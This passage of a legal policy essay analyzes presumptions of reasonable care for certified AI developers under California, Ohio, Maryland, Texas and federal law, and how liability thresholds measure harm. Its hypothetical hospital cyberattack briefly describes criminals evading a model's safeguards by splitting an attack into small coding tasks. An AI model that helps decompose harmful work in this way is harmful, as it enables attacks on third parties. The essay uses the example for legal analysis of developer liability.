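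California uses both theories. Sections 603 to 606 of the California Evidence Code (2009), which date from 1965, sort rebuttable presumptions by their purpose. Section 603 covers those that only make the present case easier to decide, such as the one about letters. Under section 604, such a presumption lasts until the opponent introduces evidence that could support a finding against the presumed fact. The jury then decides from the evidence alone, including any reasonable inference from the basic fact. Section 605 covers presumptions that also serve a wider public policy, such as keeping property titles stable. Section 606 gives the opponent of such a presumption the burden of proving that the presumed fact is untrue.

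Other states mostly follow one theory or the other. North Dakota courts explain their rule as an application of Morgan's theory. Idaho follows Thayer's, and under Idaho Rule of Evidence 301, a party rebuts a presumption with enough evidence for reasonable people to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. Where the rule doesn't define how much evidence is enough, some courts have accepted a scintilla and others have required something substantial.

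### A burden the plaintiff already has

Presumptions work best when they favor the party who has to prove the point. For example, the presumption that a mailed letter arrived helps a sender who would otherwise have to prove that it did. A developer facing a negligence claim, however, does not have to prove that it took reasonable care. Negligence law already requires the plaintiff to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it. The presumption would only repeat the first requirement under Thayer's theory and the second under Morgan's.

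Traynor wrote in *Speck* that a presumption would be "meaningless" against a party who already had the burden of proof. In that case, which arose from a head-on collision, the defendants had to prove that the injured couple had been careless too, yet the trial judge told jurors to presume that the couple had been careful. The majority agreed that the instruction was a mistake, because the couple had testified about their own driving, but thought it too minor to overturn the verdict. California later adopted Traynor's view in its official comments. According to the comment on section 606, as reproduced by Ford Motor Company, a presumption that would impose a burden the opponent already has "can have no effect on the case," and the judge should not mention it to the jury.

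Indiana has tried something very close to a presumption of reasonable care for certified developers. Since 1995, a state statute has presumed that a product was not defective, and its maker not negligent, if the product met the applicable government standards. In the case Sullivan decided, the plaintiff, Schultz, lost control of his Ford Explorer on black ice. It rolled over, and the roof collapsed and broke his neck. Ford invoked the presumption by arguing that the roof met the federal strength standard. But Schultz had to prove a defect or negligence even without the presumption, and Ford acknowledged that this was not a conventional presumption.

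The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI*, a column by defense lawyers, describes how a plaintiff overcomes the Indiana presumption. The requirements it lists are much like what any products liability plaintiff must prove, including harm from a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff without such evidence risks dismissal with or without the presumption. Indiana's Supreme Court later considered a presumption that children between seven and 14 cannot be careless about their own safety. Defendants already had to prove such carelessness, and the court called the presumption "a very modest benefit at best" in an opinion excerpted by Indiana Courts (2009).

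Even so, a weak presumption might save a developer some work. A California defendant who asks the judge to end a case before trial must first show that the plaintiff cannot prove some part of the claim. A certificate that triggers a presumption of care might be enough to show this. The plaintiff would then need to produce evidence of carelessness, just as if the developer had relied on an expert's statement.

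Traynor noted that presumptions often make the party with better access to the facts reveal them. If a customer gives undamaged goods to a storage company and gets them back damaged, courts presume that the company was negligent, because only the company knows what happened in its warehouse. An AI developer has the test results and account logs, so a presumption based on access to evidence would favor the people suing it. The best argument for a presumption in the developer's favor is that it would encourage developers to accept outside checks.

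### The wording of SB 813

When California's SB 813 reached the state Senate's Judiciary Committee in April 2025, it would have made certification of an AI model an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage, except where the defendant's misconduct was intentional. In the committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff warned that this could protect even a company that put self-driving cars on the road after noticing serious safety problems. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a much weaker protection, a presumption of due care that would cover only the developer. It would apply if a certifying body had certified the model or application "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries." A plaintiff could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption."

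The most natural reading of SB 813 is that a plaintiff would need very little evidence to overcome the presumption. Section 604 requires evidence that could support a finding against the presumed fact, while SB 813 refers only to "contrary" evidence. An expert's opinion that the developer should have tested its safeguards more thoroughly is contrary to a presumption of due care. The wording does not require the plaintiff to persuade anyone that the expert is right, or the judge to mention the presumption to the jury. A plaintiff with too little evidence to overcome the presumption would probably have lost an ordinary negligence case too.

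A developer's lawyer could argue for a stricter reading based on the words "the court finds." Under that reading, the presumption would stay in place unless the judge believed the plaintiff's evidence, so a plaintiff would have to convince the judge before reaching the jury. But California juries normally decide which witnesses to believe, and a legislature that meant to give judges so much of that work would probably have been more explicit. The wording also doesn't cover cases where the judge disbelieves evidence that the jury might believe.

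Classifying the presumption under the Evidence Code would not make it much stronger. The rebuttal clause resembles Thayer's theory because it requires only that the plaintiff introduce evidence. But the presumption was meant to encourage certification, a public policy beyond any single case, so a court might classify it under section 605. That would give the plaintiff the burden of proof on care, which section 521 already does. Under the official comment, the judge would then ignore the presumption.

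Other parts of the bill's wording make the certificate a poor guide to the developer's care. The committee amended the bill so that certifying bodies would certify particular models and applications rather than companies, yet the presumption covered the developer's care in general. A model's certificate might be weak evidence that the company checked suspicious accounts. The presumption also depended on whether the certificate was in force at the time of the injury. A developer could release a model carelessly in March, get it certified in May and have the presumption for an injury in June. A careful developer whose certificate expired the day before the injury would have no presumption. The bill also had no harm threshold and, unlike Ball's proposal, did not limit the protection to user misuse.

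The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, had objected to the earlier affirmative defense. They told the committee that companies could already argue in court that following good standards fulfilled their duty of care. The new wording would have given developers little more than this existing argument, so it met most of the objection.

The next version replaced "due care" with "reasonable care" and kept the rebuttal clause almost unchanged, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Committee staff warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 for each eight-hour court day. They also thought it might encourage lawsuits that otherwise would not be filed, which is hard to explain because the presumption favors defendants. The bill stalled that May, but a later version on "independent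 verification organizations" became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

### How to give the presumption force

The most direct way to strengthen the presumption is to raise the burden of persuasion for rebutting it. Section 662 of the California Evidence Code does this for property. It presumes that whoever holds the legal title is the full owner, and an opponent can rebut this "only by clear and convincing proof," a much higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. California's comment on section 606 quotes an old definition of such proof: "sufficiently strong to command the unhesitating assent of every reasonable mind." If jurors thought it 60 percent likely that a developer had been careless, the plaintiff would win under the preponderance standard but lose under this one.

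For the presumption to affect the jury's final decision, a bill would have to apply the clear and convincing evidence standard to that decision. If plaintiffs had to meet that standard only to get past the judge, the presumption would then disappear and the jury would use the ordinary standard. Some plaintiffs would lose earlier, but those who reached a jury would be no worse off.

A jury instruction is a milder option, and Ford got one in Indiana. The trial judge told jurors that if Ford proved its roof met the federal standard, they "may presume" that it had not been negligent. They could still find for Schultz, but they found for Ford. Sullivan upheld the instruction because *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, in the Indiana Rules of Evidence (2014), gives a presumption "continuing effect" even after the other side produces contrary evidence. He thought that without such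 an instruction, the jury might never learn of the policy behind the presumption. The state's trial lawyers' association had suggested the phrase "continuing effect" more than a decade before it helped Ford in *Schultz*. The association argued that weak and doubtful evidence should not be enough to destroy a presumption.

The instruction may make some jurors take the certificate more seriously, but nobody can say by how much. California's experience is a reason for caution. From 1931 its courts treated presumptions as a kind of evidence, and the judge in *Speck* told jurors so. Traynor called weighing a rule of law against witnesses' testimony "a mental impossibility" and thought it unfair, because jurors could give the presumption more weight than any evidence could overcome. The 1965 code ended the practice by providing that a presumption is not evidence. A judge could avoid the problem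 by telling jurors that they may infer care from the certificate but must decide from all the evidence.

A legislature could also limit what counts as rebuttal, for example to proof that the developer hid a failed test from its certifying body. A plaintiff could then no longer rebut the presumption by proving an ordinary lapse at an honestly certified company, however strong the evidence, and the presumption would start to work like a safe harbor with exceptions.

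Limits on discovery could be just as powerful. In discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In securities fraud cases, federal law generally delays discovery until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss. If a statute required people injured by an AI model to produce evidence of carelessness before they could see the developer's files, even a bursting-bubble presumption could defeat most of them, since the evidence they needed would usually be in those files. The requirement would also protect developers whose files contained the most damaging evidence. A legislature worried about legal costs could instead give plaintiffs a few specified documents first, such as the audit report and the logs for the accounts involved.

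### One lawsuit under four rules

Suppose that criminals use a certified developer's model to break into the networks of 60 hospitals and destroy $600 million of equipment, which is above the $500 million threshold that Ball gives as an example. The hospitals' investigators find that the criminals used dozens of accounts with the developer over three weeks. The hospitals do not know about two records in the developer's files. One is an email in which engineers warned that the safeguards failed whenever a user split an attack into small coding tasks. The other is a set of logs recording that automated monitoring flagged 14 of the accounts two weeks before the attack and that nobody reviewed the alerts. Four months earlier, the certifying body had audited the monitoring and approved it.

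The hospitals sue for negligence. This example assumes that the judge finds the developer owed them a duty of care and that they can prove the attack would have failed if the developer had reviewed the alerts. The outcome then depends on whether the developer breached that duty and on which of four rules the legislature has adopted: no protection, a bursting-bubble presumption, a presumption that only clear and convincing evidence can overcome, or Ball's full safe harbor.

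**Pleading.** The hospitals must first allege facts that would make the developer liable if true. Three weeks of criminal activity on its own accounts may be enough to suggest carelessness. Neither presumption should change this much, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss usually assumes the alleged facts are true and does not weigh evidence. The safe harbor, however, could end the case at this stage. If the licensing commission publishes a list of certified developers, the judge could probably accept the certificate as beyond dispute. The hospitals would then need to allege gross negligence, recklessness or deceit without having seen the email or the logs.

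Whether the developer has no protection or either presumption, the hospitals can use discovery to demand its test results, internal messages and account records, and they will find the email and the logs. Under a presumption, they will probably also ask for the certifying body's audit file to find out whether the certificate was valid and what the auditors examined, so a certified developer could face a larger discovery bill than an uncertified one. If the hospitals got past the pleading stage under the safe harbor, the judge might at first limit discovery to the certificate. But evidence of gross negligence would be in the same emails and logs as evidence of ordinary negligence, so the developer might not be able to keep them private for long.

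The developer now moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial and arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the hospitals. If the developer has no legal protection, the email and the unread alerts easily defeat that motion. They are also enough to make the first presumption, the "bursting bubble," disappear. Under the clear-and-convincing rule, the judge would normally ask whether a reasonable jury could find carelessness to that higher standard. The hospitals would probably still get a trial, but they might not if their only evidence were an expert who thought the company should have hired more reviewers. Under the safe harbor, the hospitals need evidence of gross negligence. The developer would point to its safeguards, automated monitoring and recent audit, and would have a good chance of winning.

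At trial, the hospitals argue that any reasonable developer would have reviewed the alerts. The developer replies that its system produced thousands of false alarms a week and that independent auditors had approved the way it handled them. Suppose the jurors think it 60 percent likely that the developer fell below the standard of care. The hospitals win if the developer has no protection. They also win under the bursting-bubble presumption, because the judge does not mention the presumption and the jury treats the certificate as one piece of evidence among many. The developer wins under the clear-and-convincing rule. It would also win under the safe harbor if the case somehow reached a jury, because the jurors are not sure it was careless even in the ordinary sense.

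With different evidence, the winner would be:

| What the evidence shows | No protection | Bursting-bubble presumption | Clear-and-convincing presumption | Full safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of carelessness | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Carelessness exactly as likely as not | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Carelessness probable, but with serious doubt | Hospitals | Hospitals | Developer | Developer |
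| Ordinary carelessness, clearly proved | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals | Developer |
| Gross negligence, clearly proved | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals |

The clear-and-convincing rule changes the result only when the jurors have serious doubts. Such cases may be common while experts still disagree about what a careful AI developer should do. If the engineers had written that they knew about the 14 accounts and had decided to wait until after a product launch, the jurors would have little doubt, and the higher standard would not protect the company.

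## What evidence defeats the presumption

An Ohio bill would raise the standard of proof for rebutting a presumption and allow only a listed set of facts to rebut it, which does not include ordinary carelessness.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the state attorney general license "independent verification organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a model or application had a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's alleged injuries," the court would presume that the defendant was not liable for personal injury or property damage. The presumption would protect both developers and deployers, the businesses that put models into use, and it would apply to harm of any size.

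To rebut the presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had done one of six things and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. The first is intentional, willful or reckless misconduct. The rest concern the defendant's dealings with the certifying body: obtaining the certificate through material misrepresentations or omissions, breaking promises to the body, failing to meet a condition of the certificate, not reporting new risks or known weaknesses in safeguards, and not making corrections the body had ordered. Even after rebutting the presumption, the plaintiff would presumably still have to win the underlying negligence case.

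Ohio's presumption would work much like Ball's full safe harbor, despite its name. It is stronger in that gross negligence would not defeat it, but weaker in that an honest failure to keep a promise to the certifying body could.

Representative Ty Mathews introduced HB 628 on December 11, 2025 (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The House Technology and Innovation Committee held three hearings on it in March 2026. The witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* include Gillian Hadfield and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce among the supporters and show no opponents. In November the committee still had eight AI bills before it, and Ford thought major AI regulation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year (2026, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*). If HB 628 doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce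 it in 2027.

### Three other versions

Texas has had a similar presumption for ordinary products since 2003. Under section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code (reproduced by FindLaw), courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk. A plaintiff can rebut this by establishing either that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment of those standards. The leading cases concern cars, but they raise questions that courts would also face over AI certificates.

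Congress gave sellers stronger protection in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has certified. If victims of a terrorist attack sue the seller, the court presumes that the seller can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Victims can overcome this presumption only with evidence that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department. Proof of an ordinary lapse in designing the product is not enough.

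The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) has no outside certifying body. Courts would presume that an AI system was not dangerous or defective if its developer had documented testing in line with industry best practices, reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible" and disclosed them. If children were likely to use the system, the developer would also have to address risks to them. The bill does not say how a plaintiff could rebut the presumption. A developer that could prove it had reduced risks as far as possible would hardly need the presumption, since negligence law requires only reasonable care.

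Plaintiffs in Maryland could also avoid the presumption by bringing an ordinary negligence claim, which the bill preserves, but they would then lose the bill's rule that a victim's own carelessness only reduces the damages. In its *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), the Maryland Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, asked legislators to delete the presumption because it rewarded best practices rather than safe outcomes. The group also complained that the presumption would shift the burden of proof to plaintiffs, but the bill already requires them to prove a lack of reasonable care. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a hearing on February 25 as the bill's last action.

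### Disputing whether the presumption applies

Before trying to rebut a presumption, a plaintiff can argue that it does not cover the injury. In Texas, the manufacturer has to show that the federal standard governed the risk that caused the harm.

Andrea Ruiz died in a crash in which her Kia's air bag failed to open, and her family blamed the wiring. Kia relied on a federal standard that limits the forces on a dummy in a crash test. The Texas Civil Justice League explains in *SCOTX sets nuclear verdict product liability case for oral argument* (2023) that the test assumes the air bag opens, so it did not govern the risk that the bag would stay shut. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption and found enough evidence of a design defect, according to Justia's *Kia Motors Corp. v. Ruiz* (2014). It still ordered a new trial because the trial judge had admitted irrelevant evidence.

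Whether evidence defeats the presumption depends largely on how broadly the court defines the risk. In a later case against Honda, the company asked for a definition covering any injury in a side-impact collision, but the trial judge chose one closer to the facts of the accident (Fifth Circuit, 2023).

Ohio courts would probably see similar disputes, because HB 628's presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the certifying body was licensed to check and had checked for that model. In the attack on 60 hospitals, criminals got past the developer's safeguards by splitting their work into small coding tasks. If the license covered "cyberattacks," the hospitals' losses would fall within it. If it covered "requests for malicious code," the hospitals could argue that it didn't cover this attack, because each task looked harmless and the danger came from combining them. They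 would need only the license and the certificate to make this argument, and neither is likely to be secret. A claim for lost income alone might also fall outside the presumption, if the court allowed such a claim.

### Fraud and withheld information

Ohio's HB 628, the Texas statute and the SAFETY Act all let a plaintiff defeat the presumption by proving certain kinds of deception, but the required degree of dishonesty varies. The SAFETY Act requires fraud or willful misconduct. HB 628 refers to "material misrepresentations or omissions," so a developer that mistakenly left out an important test result might lose its protection.

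The hospitals would have to compare what the developer knew with what it told the certifying body. They would need the developer's test results and internal messages from before the audit, and the body's copy of the application, correspondence and meeting notes. Suppose the engineers wrote their email about split-up attacks a month before the audit, but the developer claimed in its application that the safeguards blocked 99 percent of hacking requests. That figure could be accurate for requests sent whole and still mislead the auditors. The auditors could testify whether they would have refused the certificate if they had seen the email.

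A company usually cannot keep such documents out of a lawsuit by calling them trade secrets, but some of the evidence may never have been written down. If the developer says it explained the weakness in a phone call, and the auditor has left the certifying body and cannot remember, the hospitals must prove that conversation did not happen.

Causation may be even harder to prove. The hospitals would have to show that, had the application been honest, the certifying body would have demanded a fix, the developer would have made it in time, and the fix would have stopped these criminals. HB 628 requires clear and convincing evidence of this too. The Texas statute requires plaintiffs to show that the information a manufacturer withheld was causally related to the injury only if the manufacturer relies on the government's approval of that particular product, not if it relies on general safety standards.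 An AI certificate is more like a product approval.

### Broken promises to the certifying body

Departures from certified practice may be easier to prove than deception, because the plaintiff does not have to show what anyone knew. Suppose the developer had told the certifying body that its staff would review every serious alert within 24 hours. The logs record that nobody reviewed the alerts on 14 accounts for two weeks. If the hospitals could also prove that a prompt review would have stopped the attack, they would have a strong case for rebutting the presumption under HB 628.

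The hospitals would need the certification records and the logs. The certifying body should have the developer's promises and the conditions of the certificate, even if the developer has lost its copies. Probably only the developer has the logs, and without them the hospitals might be unable to prove when the alerts appeared or whether anyone had read them.

Vague promises would cause more trouble than trade secrets. If the developer had promised only to maintain "appropriate monitoring," its lawyers could argue that an automated system with a backlog met that promise. A certifying body that wanted its conditions to matter in court would have to include deadlines and numbers.

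The other laws treat departures differently. Under Texas law, a manufacturer whose design did not meet the federal standard never gets the presumption. Under the SAFETY Act, a later departure from the approved design does not rebut the presumption, though the seller might have trouble showing that the product it sold was still the one the department had certified.

### An inadequate standard

A developer can follow a certifying body's rules exactly and still cause a disaster because the rules were poor. Texas law allows a plaintiff to rebut the presumption on this ground, but the state's Supreme Court has made doing so difficult.

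In 2015, Sarah Milburn, 23, sat in the middle of the back row of a Honda Odyssey that had picked up her and her friends. The belt in that seat could detach at the hip and retract into the ceiling so that the seat could fold flat, and it was detached that night. Milburn pulled it across her chest and buckled it, which left her lap unbelted. When a truck hit the minivan, the strap caught her neck, and her injuries left her quadriplegic.

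Federal standards expressly allowed this kind of detachable seat belt. Milburn's lawyers ran tests in which 50 of 53 people fastened it wrongly when it was detached. The jury found that Honda was negligent and that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, and the trial court awarded Milburn just under $26 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, Justice Lehrmann held that, as a matter of law, Milburn had not rebutted the presumption.

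Evidence of a defective design was not enough to defeat the presumption, according to Gerstle Snelson's *Product Manufacturer Not Liable for Defect*. Milburn also had to show what was wrong with the standard, and her experts had not reviewed the federal agency's analysis of the risks. TCJL quotes the majority as saying that the agency had "deliberately chose[n]" to allow the detachable belt.

Justice Devine, dissenting in the Supreme Court of Texas case *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, wrote that the majority's requirements "would be impossible to satisfy" and made the presumption conclusive in practice. Justice Blacklock concurred but agreed with the dissent that juries, not federal officials, should decide whether a standard was adequate. Each had one colleague's support, so four of the nine justices took that view, although two of them still joined the majority opinion.

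The argument for deferring to a private certifying body is weaker than the argument for deferring to a federal agency. Federal agencies generally publish proposed standards, invite comments and explain their decisions. A certifying body in Ohio would file a plan with the attorney general that defines an acceptable level of risk and how to measure it. The hospitals could use the plan to check whether the body tested for split-up attacks, and they could look up what researchers had already published about them. They would also want the body's internal records of tests it considered and rejected. The body might call these records trade secrets, but a judge could let the hospitals' experts read them in confidence.

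HB 628 would make all this evidence useless for rebuttal, because an inadequate standard is not on its list. A developer that honestly passed a poor test would keep its protection. This omission is serious for AI because designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is "notoriously difficult," according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

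The bill relies on the attorney general to deal with poor standards. A certifying body must lose its license if its methods become obsolete, or if a certified model causes a material harm of the kind the body was supposed to prevent, unless the attorney general gives it a chance to fix the problem. Revocation would come too late for the 60 hospitals, because the body had its license when the criminals attacked. Victims of a second attack might benefit, since the presumption requires a certificate from a body that is licensed when the injury happens.

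A legislature could let plaintiffs rebut the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate, without letting juries rewrite every standard. For example, a plaintiff could prove that the certifying body had not tested for an attack method that was public knowledge when it issued the certificate.

### Dangers discovered after certification

Suppose instead that the engineers discovered the weakness two months after the audit. Under HB 628, failing to tell the certifying body about "known shortcomings of existing mitigation measures" would be a ground for rebuttal. But if the developer forwarded the email to the body the next morning, this ground would disappear, even if it kept selling the model unchanged. The presumption would normally last until the body ordered a correction and the developer failed to make it. If the body took three months to respond and the attack came in the second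 month, the hospitals would probably have to prove recklessness.

The hospitals would therefore need to find out when the developer and the certifying body each learned of the weakness, using the developer's bug reports, incident records and messages and the certifying body's files. Outside researchers who had warned the developer might have copies of their warnings, so a gap in the company's records would not necessarily end the claim. But if nobody had ever looked for the weakness, there would be nothing to disclose and no record to find.

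The SAFETY Act demands less of sellers, because its ground for rebuttal concerns only information they submitted during the department's review of the technology. The Texas statute covers information that a manufacturer withheld after marketing began, but its part on general standards requires that the information bear on whether those standards were adequate.

### Gross negligence

Ball would withdraw the safe harbor from a grossly negligent developer, whereas HB 628 requires at least recklessness. The difference is largely what the developer knew. If the company had set up automated monitoring but assigned nobody to read the alerts, a jury might find gross negligence. To prove recklessness, the hospitals would also need evidence such as a message showing that managers knew nobody was reading the alerts.

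The engineers' email would help the hospitals if it had reached someone with the authority to act. The hospitals would want to know who received it, what managers said about it and how much they thought a fix would cost. The certifying body would probably have none of this information. The developer's lawyers might claim attorney-client privilege, which can keep a document out of the case, but copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion does not usually make it privileged. If managers had discussed the problem only in person, the hospitals would have to rely on the managers' testimony.

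Neither the Texas statute nor the SAFETY Act lists gross negligence as a ground for rebuttal. In Texas, even a manufacturer that knew its design was dangerous could keep the presumption if the federal standard was adequate and it had hidden nothing relevant from the government.

### The grounds compared

| Ground | Ohio HB 628 (pending) | Maryland HB 712 (not enacted) | Texas section 82.008 | SAFETY Act |
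|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or withheld information | Yes, including material omissions | Not specified | Yes | Only fraud or willful misconduct in the application |
| Departure from approved practice | Yes, if it broke a promise, condition or order | Developer must first prove good practices | No presumption if the design did not comply | No |
| Inadequate standard | No | Not specified | Yes, but difficult since *Milburn* | No |
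| Danger discovered later | Yes, if the defendant did not tell the certifying body | Not specified | Only if the manufacturer withheld relevant information | No |
| Gross negligence | No, unless reckless, willful or intentional | Not specified | No | No |
| Plaintiff's burden in rebuttal | Clear and convincing evidence of the ground and proximate cause | Not specified | Must "establish" a ground, by the ordinary civil standard | Not specified in the statute |

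### Trade secrets and missing records

American courts rarely let a company withhold important evidence just because it is a trade secret. They usually issue a protective order, which limits who can read the documents, sometimes to the other side's lawyers and experts. HB 628 would let certifying bodies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their annual reports, but it would not give them or developers a right to withhold those details in a lawsuit.

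The redactions could still matter before anyone sues. Each annual report must describe the corrections the body ordered and whether developers made them, and the state would publish a redacted version. A hospital's lawyers might therefore learn of an ignored order without the developer's help. But the body could remove that passage if it believed in good faith that it was competitively sensitive, and the lawyers might then decide the case was too weak to bring.

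Missing records are a bigger problem, because in Ohio the plaintiff has to rebut the presumption. The Ohio bill would require certifying bodies to keep the documents behind each annual report for ten years, but it does not say who would keep them if a body closed. That could easily happen if the body lost its license after a disaster. Developers would have no general duty to keep records, though a certifying body could make this a condition of the certificate.

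Suppose the developer deleted user logs after 30 days to protect privacy, and the hospitals took six months to discover which model the criminals had used. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful. Even when a company breaks this duty, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume lost electronic records were unfavorable to it only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

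Missing records would hurt a developer more under Maryland's bill, because it would need proof of "documented" testing to get the presumption at all. Ohio legislators could similarly deny the presumption to any developer that cannot produce the logs it promised the certifying body it would keep.

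## Setting and measuring the harm threshold

The $600 million of equipment wrecked at the 60 hospitals was well above Ball's example threshold. Many cases would be closer to the threshold, and their outcome would depend on which losses count and who adds them up.

### The figures in use

Ball does not explain why he chose $500 million. The same figure appears in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In the late version reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the figure applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill counted only "mass casualties," which it did not define. A radiological attack that made a business district unusable but killed nobody could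 have qualified only under a catch-all clause for harms of "comparable severity."

SB 53, the transparency law California enacted in September 2025, uses a higher dollar figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that an earlier draft required more than 100 people. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act, which is unrelated to the federal RISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the threshold as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final version as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured,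 or more than $1 billion.

| Text | People | Money | Losses that count | Linked incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's paper | Deaths, number left open | $500 million | Property damage | Counts by "incident" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties," undefined | $500 million, adjusted for inflation from 2026 | "Damage" | Includes a "series of cyberattacks" |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property, excluding lost equity value | Single incident only |
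| New York RAISE Act (final) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property | Single incident only |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Damages to rights in property" | Not specified |

Most of these thresholds serve a different purpose from Ball's. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk so that developers know which dangers to assess and report. A company can plan for a disaster without knowing whether it would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, but under a liability rule that difference could decide the lawsuit. Of the four bills in the table, only SB 3444 would have used its figure to decide whether victims could recover damages, and it applied its liability shield to harms above the threshold. Legislators who borrow a number from a transparency law will therefore get little help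 in measuring actual losses against it.

Stephen Martin, a commentator who put questions to Ball about the framework, argues for a much lower figure. Ball treats the threshold as optional, but Martin thinks it is necessary because developers should keep some of the risk themselves. He would also require them to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine developers' safety tests. He argues that the threshold should be low enough to worry developers but high enough not to encourage plaintiffs to inflate their claims to reach it. He suggests two or three times the median "nuclear verdict," a jury award of more than $10 million. That median is $23.8 million, which would put the threshold at about $48 million to $71 million.

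Martin's range is between a tenth and a seventh of Ball's figure, and the two are measured differently. Martin's benchmark comes from single lawsuits, often over personal injuries, while Ball would add up the property damage from a whole incident. Two awards the size of Sarah Milburn's at trial, which was just under $26 million, would together exceed the bottom of Martin's range. Sixty hospitals losing $1 million each would also fall within it. At that level, the safe harbor would cover isolated injuries and modest business losses, but hardly any attack on many victims at once. Martin might welcome that, but the median depends on where lawyers decided that a verdict becomes "nuclear," which has nothing to do with AI. He acknowledges that the right number needs its own research.

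### People and dollars

Ball's example counts property damage and deaths but not injuries. If a criminal used a model to contaminate a city's water and left 5,000 people with permanent kidney damage, the harm could fall below both of his thresholds. SB 53 and SB 3444 avoid this by counting serious injuries, though neither bill defines "serious." A drafter could borrow a test from the nuclear rules described below, which count people hospitalized by radiation within 30 days. Hospital admissions are easy to count, but a 30-day limit misses illnesses that develop slowly.

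Separate thresholds for people and property also create a gap. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds, although most people would consider it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion and hurt nobody. One solution is to express each harm as a percentage of its threshold and count any event whose total exceeds 100 percent. Forty deaths are 80 percent of 50, and $900 million is 90 percent of $1 billion, so this attack would qualify with a total of 170 percent.

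The two thresholds in a bill should also relate to each other. SB 3444 treats 100 people as equivalent to $1 billion, or $10 million per person, while SB 53 implies about $20 million per person. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, Ball's $500 million threshold would correspond to about 38 deaths.

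Inflation lowers the real value of any fixed dollar threshold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its figure every year, but SB 53 and SB 3444 have no such provision.

### Which losses count

The wording of the property damage definition matters most when a disaster causes financial loss without physical damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered damage to "rights in money or property." The enacted law refers to damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property. Stolen savings would probably count under either version. Income a hospital lost while its network was down might have counted under the draft, but is much less likely to count under the enacted law. In a cyberattack, lost income can easily exceed the cost of new equipment.

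SB 53 expressly excludes loss of equity value. Without that exclusion, an afternoon's fall in the share prices of the companies involved could count as more than $1 billion in damage, even if the attack did little lasting damage. SB 3444 had no such exclusion, and a lawyer could have argued that a shareholder's loss was damage to "rights in property."

Ball's $500 million threshold covers "property damage," and his paper elsewhere includes digital property among the things his scheme should protect. Wiped patient records would therefore probably count, but their value is hard to determine. A hospital with good backups might restore them for $200,000, while one without backups might never recover them. If the threshold depends on actual cost, careless victims raise the total and make it easier for everyone else to sue.

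State legislatures must also decide whether to count losses in other states. If only 10 of the 60 hospitals were in the state whose law applied, their combined losses of about $100 million would, on their own, be far below the threshold.

### One incident or many

Ball's example of 10,000 AI-assisted frauds in a day shows why it matters whether losses are added together. If each victim lost $50,000, the total would be $500 million, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. If each fraud were counted separately, a developer could make the same mistake thousands of times and keep its safe harbor.

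Under SB 53, the harm must arise from a "single incident." The earlier draft that MultiState described also included a single "scheme, or course of conduct," which would have made it much easier to combine the frauds if one gang committed them all. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an April version of SB 1047, counted damage from cyberattacks "via a single incident or multiple related incidents." The later text changed this to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks."

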